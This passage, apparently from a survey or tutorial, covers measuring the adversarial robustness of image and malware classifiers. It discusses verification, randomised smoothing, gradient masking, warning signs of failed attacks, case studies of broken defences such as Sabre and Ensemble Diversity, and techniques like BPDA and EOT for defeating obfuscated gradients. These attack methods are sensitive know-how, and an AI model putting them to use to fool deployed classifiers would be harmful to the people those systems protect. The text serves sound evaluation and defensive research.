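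A wide gap does not show whether the attack or the proof is weak. An older verifier, α-CROWN, proved only 0.5% on the CIFAR-10 network, and an earlier version of Chiu and colleagues' method proved 9%. The network was the same each time, so most of the original gap came from weak proofs. Attacks can improve too. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) replaced PGD with a more exact optimisation method and obtained markedly tighter upper bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. These bounds are on the classification margin, though, and a lower margin reduces robust accuracy only on images where it falls below zero.

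### Why the check stops at small networks

A network with k unstable units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off states for those units. Solvers rule out most of them without trying each one, but the worst-case running time is still exponential in k. Exact verification is NP-hard in general, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast on every network.

Solving time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the size of the network. Two of the MNIST networks in the table have the same 4,804 ReLU units. One had certified training and averaged 121 unstable units per image at a budget of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The other was trained against PGD and averaged 546, and the solver took 136 seconds per image and ran out of time on 3% of the images. The ResNet has 107,496 units, but certified training left fewer than 2,000 of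 them unstable. A larger budget usually makes more units unstable.

Faster verifiers replace the exact set of values that a layer can produce with a simpler, larger set. Their proofs are still valid, but they can't certify some robust images, because the larger set contains values that no permitted image could produce. For example, the corners of the smallest box around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image. These errors build up from layer to layer. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a choice for deep networks between complete verifiers, which take exponential time, and incomplete ones, which lose too much precision.

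Neural network verification has made real progress, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call it an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They also describe a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but networks compute with rounded numbers, so the label of an input extremely close to the decision boundary can depend on the software that runs the network.

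The networks whose exact robust accuracy is known are an unusual sample, because they are small and many were trained in ways that made proofs easier. PGD's modest error on them at small perturbation budgets is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a large network with an unusual defence.

### Certified accuracy by randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for larger networks because it needs only their labels. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If the right label has probability p under this noise, moving the image by an ℓ2 distance r cannot reduce that probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right label therefore keeps its majority for every r below

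σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, this certified radius is 0.32. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that get the right label and have a certified radius at least that large.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each image may need thousands of classifications. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. For a CIFAR-10 image, that radius covers all changes of up to about 4.4 colour levels per channel of each pixel, roughly half the common ℓ∞ budget of eight. More noise increases the radius for a given p but makes the images harder to classify.

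The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets. The comparison slightly favours adversarial training, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound.

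### Scoring a defence that uses randomness

If a defence makes random choices, the same altered image can get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. Suppose an attacker has found an image that gets the right label 30% of the time. Its score depends heavily on the rule:

- With one draw, the defence has a 30% chance of getting credit for the image.
- With expected accuracy, the image contributes 0.3 to the total.
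- If the attack must succeed on ten draws out of ten, it does so with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the defence almost always gets credit.
- If the attack needs only one success in ten draws, the defence almost never gets credit.

Expected accuracy fits the usual white-box threat model, in which the attacker knows how the defence draws its random values but has to choose the image before the draw. One draw per image estimates the same average with more noise than several draws would. Croce and Hein averaged over five runs, and their robust accuracies had standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.85 points across runs.

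The ten-out-of-ten rule favours the defender, so it is useful for showing that a defence has failed. Athalye and colleagues applied it to a defence that randomly switches off units in the network. At a budget of 0.031, accuracy was 0% under their ordinary scoring and still below 10% under the ten-out-of-ten rule. A defender who reported accuracy under this rule would overstate the defence's robustness.

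Counting an image as a failure if the defence mislabels it even once is right when the attacker can keep resubmitting it, as some real attackers can. Zhang and colleagues note that somebody attacking a commercial system could test altered images through a private account before publishing one. However, this rule also counts ordinary mistakes. A defence that mislabels every unaltered image on 10% of draws would fail on 65% of images within ten draws, even without an attack. The tester should therefore score unaltered images by the same rule. A tester who picks the most damaging of many altered images should also score it again on fresh draws, since it may have looked the most damaging by chance.

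### The norm, the budget and the sample

A robust accuracy figure applies only to the norm, budget and dataset used in the test. Croce and Hein attacked a randomised CIFAR-10 model that classified 91% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy was 48% at a budget of 4/255 and 10% at 8/255. They also attacked two networks from a 2020 paper by Rice and colleagues, both at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and 19.0% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

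Robust accuracy also has sampling error, because the test images are only a sample of the images the classifier might be given. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50% accuracy, the margin is 3.1 points either way on 1,000 images and about one point on 10,000. A score of 51% on 1,000 images therefore doesn't show that a defence is better than one that scored 49% on a different 1,000. Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the tester can count the images on which their results differ.

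Testing more images reduces the sampling error but doesn't reveal the adversarial examples that the attack missed. A weak attack on 10,000 images gives a precise estimate of the model's accuracy against that attack, which is higher than its accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

### Does a slower attack mean a safer model?

The definition of R does not depend on how long it takes to find an adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues therefore object to artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, and Carlini and colleagues ask testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary. Estimates of how much computation an attack needs have also proved unreliable. The designers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an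 attack by averaging gradients over random draws, and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

A defence that only slows an attack can still be useful, because real attackers have limited computing time. Slow password hashing, for example, protects users by making each guess take longer. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence meant for security should have a threat model that realistically describes some adversary. How much the delay matters depends on how many adversarial examples the attacker needs. Raising the time per image from one second to ten makes no difference to somebody who wants to get one picture past a filter, but a spammer who needs a million different pictures would need about 116 days of processor time instead of 12.

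The spammer's case is a good reason to report an attack's processor time alongside robust accuracy, but not to stop an attack early and call the result robust accuracy. A defender could claim 60% accuracy against anyone who uses up to an hour of processor time per image, and other researchers could test that. The claim would still be hard to establish, because an undiscovered attack might need less time than the best known one.

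## How can a failed attack be told from a robust model?

An attack may find no adversarial example because none exists, because it stopped too soon, or because it followed gradients that did not lead to one. The measured robust accuracy is high in all three cases. PGD chooses each step from the gradient alone, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples.

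### Masked and obfuscated gradients

A model's gradients are masked if they are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. Training alone can cause this, when a network learns weights that make its gradients point the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from how the defence is built, whether or not its designer intended it. They studied nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models that the designers chose.

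A reader can often spot obfuscated gradients by looking for rounding, randomness or long loops in the description of a defence. But gradient masking that a network has learned shows up only in its behaviour under attack.

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradient. The examples below use one input, which the attacker may change by up to 0.1, and the label is right as long as the margin m is positive.

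Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because an operation has no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. Suppose a defence rounds its input x to one decimal place, and the margin is m = 0.25 − round(10x)/10. At x = 0.22 the input rounds to 0.2 and the margin is 0.05. At x = 0.26 it rounds to 0.3 and the margin is −0.05, so there is an adversarial example only 0.04 away. But the graph of m is a staircase with zero slope at 0.22, so PGD doesn't move from there.

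Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. Suppose a change of size d to the input gives a margin of m = 0.05 − d + 0.01 · sin(1000d + θ), with a fresh random angle θ at every use. The sine term never moves the margin by more than 0.01, so at d = 0.1 the margin is always negative and the label is always wrong. But the slope of the sine term swings between −10 and 10, which usually outweighs the steady slope of −1. A sign step based on a single draw therefore goes in the right direction only 53% of the time. The average slope over many draws is −1, which is why attackers average gradients over a defence's randomness, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

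Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into the next. Suppose each round replaces x with 3x² − 2x³, which pushes values below 0.5 towards 0 and values above 0.5 towards 1, and m is 0.5 minus the final value. After ten rounds, 0.45 has become almost exactly 0 and 0.55 almost exactly 1, so a change of 0.1 flips the label. The size of m's slope at 0.45 is then about 10⁻⁸, and a few rounds later it is too small to store as a 32-bit number. At 0.5, every round multiplies the slope by 1.5, so its size is about 58 after ten rounds and 4 × 10¹⁷ after a hundred.

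### The early case of distillation

Defensive distillation had this problem, and its inventors published the evidence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attributed the sharp fall in attack success to a 10³⁰-fold reduction in the gradients attackers use, and regarded the small gradients as a form of robustness. They also found that, on one network, the minimum number of features an attacker had to alter rose by about 800%.

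The gradients were small because a distilled network produces very large logits, which leave the cross-entropy loss almost flat. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the logits down during the attack and made two other minor changes to a standard method. They obtained the wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change any label, so the network was already vulnerable to these adversarial examples without the scaling. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

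### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. All five take little effort to check, and a reader can often do so from the tables in a paper.

One sign of a failed attack is that a single-step attack beats an iterative one. FGSM is PGD with one step of the full budget, so PGD with a hundred steps of any size should do at least as well. If FGSM fools the model on more images, PGD has probably become stuck at a local maximum. The fault may instead lie in the test, because steps that are too short produce the same result, as the study of cybersecurity classifiers found, and so can faulty software. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point of the search, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one did not. The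 sign can also be absent when gradient masking is total, because a gradient of exactly zero stops both attacks.

A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and run any black-box attack. If queries alone find more adversarial examples, following the gradient is making the attack worse. A black-box attack's failure to find more is weaker evidence that the gradient attack works, because searching without gradients is slow and a black-box attack with too few queries can lose even to a poor gradient attack. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if a black-box attack achieves a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based ones. Pintor and colleagues warn that this flag can miss flawed evaluations when the black-box attack has too few queries.

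An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a budget of 0.5 is enough to erase the image, since it lets the attacker turn every pixel mid-grey. Every test image then becomes the same input, so a model with ten equally common classes can label at most 10% of them correctly. Tramèr and colleagues applied this check to Temporal Dependency, a detector of tampered speech recordings. Its designers' unlimited attack had sometimes failed, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that the evaluation contained an error. Their own attack succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system. An attack that passes this check can still get stuck when it has to stay close to the original image, so passing is weak evidence that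 the attack works at a budget of 8/255.

Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 random points or more. If noise succeeds where PGD fails, adversarial examples must be common and the gradients must not be leading PGD to them. The tester learns very little if noise fails too. In the linear model with 3,072 weights of 0.01, for example, an image with a margin of 0.1 is practically safe from noise within a budget of 8/255, but a single gradient step within that budget causes the model to misclassify it.

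Random search can also succeed simply because the defence is random. Tramèr and colleagues tried a few thousand random perturbations on a defence built from generative classifiers, and its MNIST accuracy fell below 50%. They then noticed that it mislabelled even unaltered images 5–10% of the time. The attack succeeded mostly because repeated queries eventually produced an error of this kind.

Finally, a larger budget should help the attacker. Every change allowed at ε = 0.03 is also allowed at 0.06, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε. If measured accuracy stays flat as ε grows, the attack is not using the larger budget, possibly because the tester left the step size fixed. Ten steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by at most 0.03, whatever the budget.

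Athalye and colleagues caution that a defence may have masked gradients without showing any of these signs. Even when the gradients are good, the attack used to test the defence may have been a poor one.

### Ensemble Diversity: an attack that stopped early

Ensemble Diversity, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, had no obvious way of masking gradients. It trains several networks together and rewards them for spreading their probabilities over the wrong classes in different ways. Its designers hoped that a perturbation that fooled one network would not fool the others, and they reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

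FGSM did worse than the iterative attacks, as expected, so the first warning sign was absent, but Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious for other reasons. At ε = 0.02 the ensemble appeared more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%, and the paper's main text did not comment on this. The basic iterative method also tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start. The iterative attacks used only ten steps of ε/10, which suggested that they had not converged.

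Starting from the designers' own code and weights, Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A second kind of attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

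Taking more than 250 steps made no difference, so the last images needed a different search. The second attack, the Brendel–Bethge attack, comes from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, whose abstract describes it as more reliable than other gradient attacks when gradients are masked. While PGD starts near the original image and moves outwards, this attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the model already gets wrong and follows the boundary between right and wrong labels back towards the original. Here the starting images came from PGD with a budget of 0.15.

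The original figure fell by nearly half when the attack took longer steps. The designers had reported results for several attacks, but the basic iterative method, PGD and a version with momentum are too alike to count as separate tests.

### Error Correcting Codes: unstable arithmetic

Verma and Swami's Error Correcting Codes defence, from 2019, trains many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. Every class has its own pattern of answers, and the defence returns the class whose pattern is closest to the networks' answers. The paper reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. One point on a graph showed nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which was a clue that the attack had failed, because that budget allows an attacker to turn every image solid grey.

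The designers drew the opposite conclusion from the same graph, describing the rapid fall in accuracy as crucial evidence that the defence did not rely on gradient masking. Accuracy did fall as the budget grew, so the defence passed the fifth check. But a true robust accuracy of 40% at ε = 0.5 was impossible, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes.

Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the code. Each network's output went through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The code then took a logarithm, applied the softmax and, for the attack's loss, took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically very unstable. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed slope there is zero.

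Removing the final sigmoids and the logarithm that followed, and replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss, brought accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 20%. Three changes to the search then brought it below 5%: targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, running each of those attacks from five starting points, and counting an image as broken if any step of an attack fooled the model. Most of the false robustness had come from the arithmetic in the final layers and the loss, and the rest from a search that was not thorough enough.

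### Checklists and automatic checks

In their 2019 evaluation guidelines, Carlini and colleagues turn the warning signs into tests that defenders can run on their own work. Their checklist includes a precise threat model, accuracy on unaltered inputs, a graph of attack success against the budget, and confirmation that adaptive attacks do better than any others. They also recommend gradient-free attacks, random noise of the permitted size, and tests with parts of the defence removed. Releasing code matters too, because Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences they attacked as evaluating them.

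Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and warn against following them blindly. They dated the list 18 February 2019 and expected the common mistakes to change. An appendix to *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) illustrates the danger. It reports several kinds of attack, including one designed for the model. But under the item asking for a precise threat model, it lists things the defence does not have, such as a detector, a denoiser or obfuscated gradients, which doesn't specify what an attacker may do.

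Pintor and colleagues tried to make some of these checks automatic. Their software watches an attack as it runs and reports six kinds of failure:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error.
- The loss is unstable. The software samples 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 and checks whether the loss changes by 10% or more on average.
- The attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it.
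- The search had not finished. The best loss was still improving in the last ten steps, by at least 1% of its total range.
- The attack fooled a stand-in for the defended model, but not the model itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

They applied the software to seven published defences, most of which they chose because other researchers had already shown that the original evaluations were wrong. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images before and after they repaired the attack.

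| Defence | Failures in the original attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Zero gradient; unlimited attack fails | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only each layer's largest activations | Unstable loss; discarded success; unfinished search; unlimited attack fails | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Unstable loss; discarded success; unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
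| Ensemble Diversity | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one of its detectors) | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | No usable gradient; attack fooled only the stand-in | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a class for suspicious inputs | Unfinished search; unlimited attack fails | 75% | 3% |

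As controls, Pintor and colleagues tested an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Neither set off any of the indicators, and their robust accuracies were 0% and 48%. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators were still active after the repairs, so the robust accuracy of 9% is probably still too high.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes on six recently published robust models, five of them listed on RobustBench. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each model, and on all ten for one model. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. The failures show that the attacks can get stuck. But they occurred with no limit on the perturbation, and Pintor and colleagues did not go on to find a lower accuracy at a limit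 of 8/255, so the published figures may still be nearly right.

The repairs are only partly automatic. Software can lengthen a search or keep the best point it has found, but a person has to design a new loss when the attack gets stuck using the old one. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

### Planting an example that the attack must find

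All the checks so far depend on an attack behaving oddly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) instead test the attack on a problem with a known solution. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then run the defender's original attack on the altered model. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real model is no evidence of robustness.

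For a classifier whose last layer is linear, the test works as follows for each image:

1. Keep every layer except the last, along with any cleaning or rounding that the defence applies.
2. Draw random points well inside the permitted region, and others exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
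4. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the original image.

Every edge point is within the budget and has a different label from the original image, so each one is an adversarial example. The attack's score is the share of images on which it finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones, because unusually large or small logits can themselves make an attack fail.

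A test like this can be too easy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also try random points, about as many as the attack has steps, and expect the attack to do much better. They can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge points, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. The difficulty mattered for one of the defences, by Mustafa and colleagues, whose robust accuracy three attacks had measured at 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks found adversarial examples less often, while the strongest still found one every time.

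Defences that use a detector need two versions of the test, and an adequate attack must pass both. In the regular version, the planted points must escape the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this version if the detector seldom rejects points in the new problem, so in the inverted version the attack must find a point that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The original attack on one of the remaining two, by Sarkar and colleagues, found a planted example for only 4% of images, a score of 0.04, because a coding mistake let the network's normalisation layers keep updating their statistics, which changed the model during the attack. With the mistake corrected and 75 PGD steps instead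 of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions of the test. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test wrongly passed the two evaluations for different reasons. In one evaluation, the attack worked, but the defenders had set it to move images away from the model's predicted label rather than the true label. On images the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted model labels every starting image correctly, so the test could not detect this problem. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to separate a good attack from a bad one.

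Eleven out of thirteen is a good detection rate, but attackers eventually broke all thirteen defences, so the experiment does not measure how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences also failed the test. A low score therefore shows that an attack misses adversarial examples, but not how many it misses on the real model.

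### Sabre: one line of code

Reviewers can overlook published warning signs. In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted Sabre, a defence that filters each input before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) points out two problems in Sabre's reported results. Accuracy was about 93% at ε = 0.5, and on a set of spoken commands it rose from 83.57% with no attack to 95.68% under 20-step PGD. An attacker can always leave the input alone, so an attack that raises accuracy is worse than no attack. When Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 checklist and asked what was concerning, it identified both problems.

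The cause was a single line in the evaluation code. It applied Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique for attacking defences that have no usable gradient by substituting an approximate one. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, so BPDA replaced a good gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed the line, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%. Increasing the number of attack steps from seven to 100 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was also 0%.

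Sabre's authors then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each with one small change:

- The second version rounded the inputs, using a supposedly smooth rounding function whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so gradients pointed away from the adversarial examples. Replacing that slope using BPDA raised attack success to 100% on a CIFAR-10 model that Carlini had trained with the published code. On MNIST, where the defence turned every pixel black or white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images.
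- The third rounded inputs to eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, and the defence appeared to be 90% accurate. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and measured 0%.
- In the fourth, PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of each step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The defenders replied that the filter gets stronger as noise increases, so it may also remove more of the noise in ordinary inputs. That could explain why accuracy rises under a particular attack, but not how worst-case accuracy could be higher than accuracy on unaltered inputs. On the result at ε = 0.5, they accepted the theory but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find the perturbations. However, turning an image grey needs no search, and in making this argument they conceded the main point, that the 93% measured the attack.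 They also considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can choose not to use it.

### Two recent papers

Defenders now often report checks for masking. Their results need the same reading as any other attack results.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, protect a malware classifier with two mechanisms that could each obscure its gradients. The system estimates the classifier's uncertainty from ten passes with random units switched off, and it rounds the input features more coarsely when uncertainty is high. Standard white-box attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of samples. Two black-box attacks succeeded less often, on 24.3% and 18.7%, so the second warning sign is absent. An attack that used BPDA to handle the rounding and EOT to handle the randomness succeeded on 31.5%. Because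 this figure is similar to those for the standard white-box attacks, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the robustness is genuine.

The last of those figures should have worried them, because an attack built for the defence ought to beat attacks that were not. This one did worse than 20-step PGD (35.2%) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (37.2%). It was also limited to 50 queries per sample and used 38 on average, while the black-box attacks could make 3,000 or 5,000. If each of the ten random passes counts as a query, 50 queries allow five gradient steps.

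The other attacks look weak too. AutoPGD, which takes many steps and adjusts their size, did no better than one-step FGSM, at 31.2%. Even with no defence in place, the white-box attacks succeeded on only 68% to 75% of samples. One of these was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which should succeed almost every time if it has no budget, and the paper lists none for it. FGSM had a budget of 0.3 and PGD had 0.1, so their results are not directly comparable. These problems don't prove that the defence is weak, but they make the 31.5% figure poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do. The obvious next test is the same adapted attack with thousands of steps.

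Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) were more careful in the second paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. They add a small module to an adversarially trained network that scales down some of its internal signals, and they chose a smooth design specifically to avoid obfuscated gradients. The defence passes the three checks they report on CIFAR-10: accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps (from 1 to 200), accuracy falls as the budget grows (from 2/255 to 64/255), and the black-box attack in AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, is weaker than the three that use gradients.

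Their other results are less reassuring. The paper also reports accuracy for the same trained network with the module switched off:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Trained with the module, module off | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with the module, module on | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

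Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD, but only 0.7 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Nearly all of the module's improvement at test time is therefore against PGD. The three checks could miss this because two vary only the steps or the budget of PGD, and the third compares gradient attacks with a weaker black-box attack.

The total gain of three points under AutoAttack may well be real, and most of it seems to come from training with the module. But the formula for the module's mask includes random noise. If that noise is present at test time, an attacker should average gradients over many draws, and Gonçalves and colleagues describe no attack that does this.

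## How are useful gradients recovered when a defence hides them?

When a defence makes the gradient useless, an attacker can often construct a better one, because PGD only needs a roughly correct direction. Athalye and colleagues matched a technique to each kind of obfuscated gradient. If a step in the defence has no usable derivative, they use the derivative of a similar, smooth function instead. If the defence is random, they average over the randomness. If the defence runs a long loop, they change the variable they search over to avoid differentiating the loop.

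### Borrowing a derivative

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through every layer and stores the results. The backward pass starts at the loss and multiplies by the derivative of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. If a defence rounds its input, the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, which makes the whole product zero.

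Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces only the bad factor:

1. Run the real defended model on the current image, rounding included.
2. Work backwards through the classifier as usual, using the stored values.
3. On reaching the step with no usable derivative, multiply by the derivative of a smooth function that gives similar outputs.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step with the result, and repeat.

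The simplest case is a defence that cleans an image x into a similar image g(x) before classifying it. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use the identity function as the substitute. Its derivative is 1, so

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ the gradient of L(f(u), y) with respect to u, taken at u = g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned copy, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. Bengio, Léonard and Courville had described the same trick in 2013 as a way to train networks, and called it the "straight-through estimator".

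Take the two-pixel model from earlier, with margin m = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, and suppose a defence rounds both inputs to one decimal place. At (0.50, 0.40) the true gradient is zero, so PGD does not move. BPDA ignores the rounding on the way back and finds that −m has gradient (−2, 3). Each sign step of 0.04 therefore lowers the first pixel and raises the second:

| Step | Image | Image after rounding | Margin |
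|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44) | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48) | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.20 |

The first step has no effect on the margin, but the second moves both pixels across a rounding threshold and changes the label. The defence has made this image easier to attack. Changing each pixel by 0.051 is enough to flip the label when the input is rounded, while the classifier without rounding requires a change of 0.06.

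The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass, because otherwise they are attacking a different model. Suppose the image starts at (0.50, 0.34), the budget is 0.1, and the attacker removes the rounding from both passes. The attack ends at (0.40, 0.44), where the unrounded margin is −0.02, so it appears to succeed. But the defended model rounds that image to (0.4, 0.4), computes a margin of 0.10 and labels it correctly. In a deep network, the gradient also varies from point to point, and the useful one is at the image the classifier actually receives. Athalye and colleagues found that substituting on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend, two defences described below.

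Each BPDA step follows a slightly inaccurate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. The errors matter little as long as they are not all in the same direction.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

Suppose a defence applies a random transformation t to the image at every use. The attacker cannot know which t the defence will draw, so the sensible target is the average loss over all of them. If there are finitely many transformations, that average is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The same exchange works for continuous distributions under mild conditions, provided the distribution does not depend on x:

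∇ₓ E[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(t(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Here E is the average over the defence's randomness and t₁ to tₙ are n fresh draws. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

A single draw can mislead the attacker. For example, a pixel's derivative might be +5 on half the draws and −3 on the other half. The mean is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But PGD keeps only the sign, which is positive half the time and negative half the time, so the pixel makes no progress on average. Taking the sign discards the sizes of the two derivatives, which are needed to find the right direction. If the attacker averages ten draws before taking the sign, the step goes the right way 83% of the time. With a hundred draws, it does so 99.4% of the time.

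The idea of averaging over randomness came from an attempt to make physical objects that a classifier would get wrong from any angle. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) averaged over simulated viewpoints, lighting and printing errors, drawing new poses at each step of the optimisation. They 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to be classified as a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice. The same calculation applies to a randomised defence, except that the attacker averages over the defence's random choices instead of changes in viewpoint, lighting and printing.

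### Searching where the loop does nothing

Some defences clean an image by running their own optimisation, perhaps for hundreds of rounds, which makes gradients taken through it vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem with a method they call reparameterisation. They write the altered image as x = h(z), where h is smooth and produces only images that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z using the gradient of f(h(z)), where f is the classifier, and doesn't have to differentiate through the cleaning step.

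For example, suppose a defence uses a slow search to replace every two-pixel image with the nearest one whose pixels are equal. The attacker considers only images of the form (z, z), which the search does not change. For these images, the margin is 2z − 3z + 0.5, or 0.5 − z, so it falls from 0.05 at z = 0.45 to −0.05 at z = 0.55. The attacker can find this without differentiating the search.

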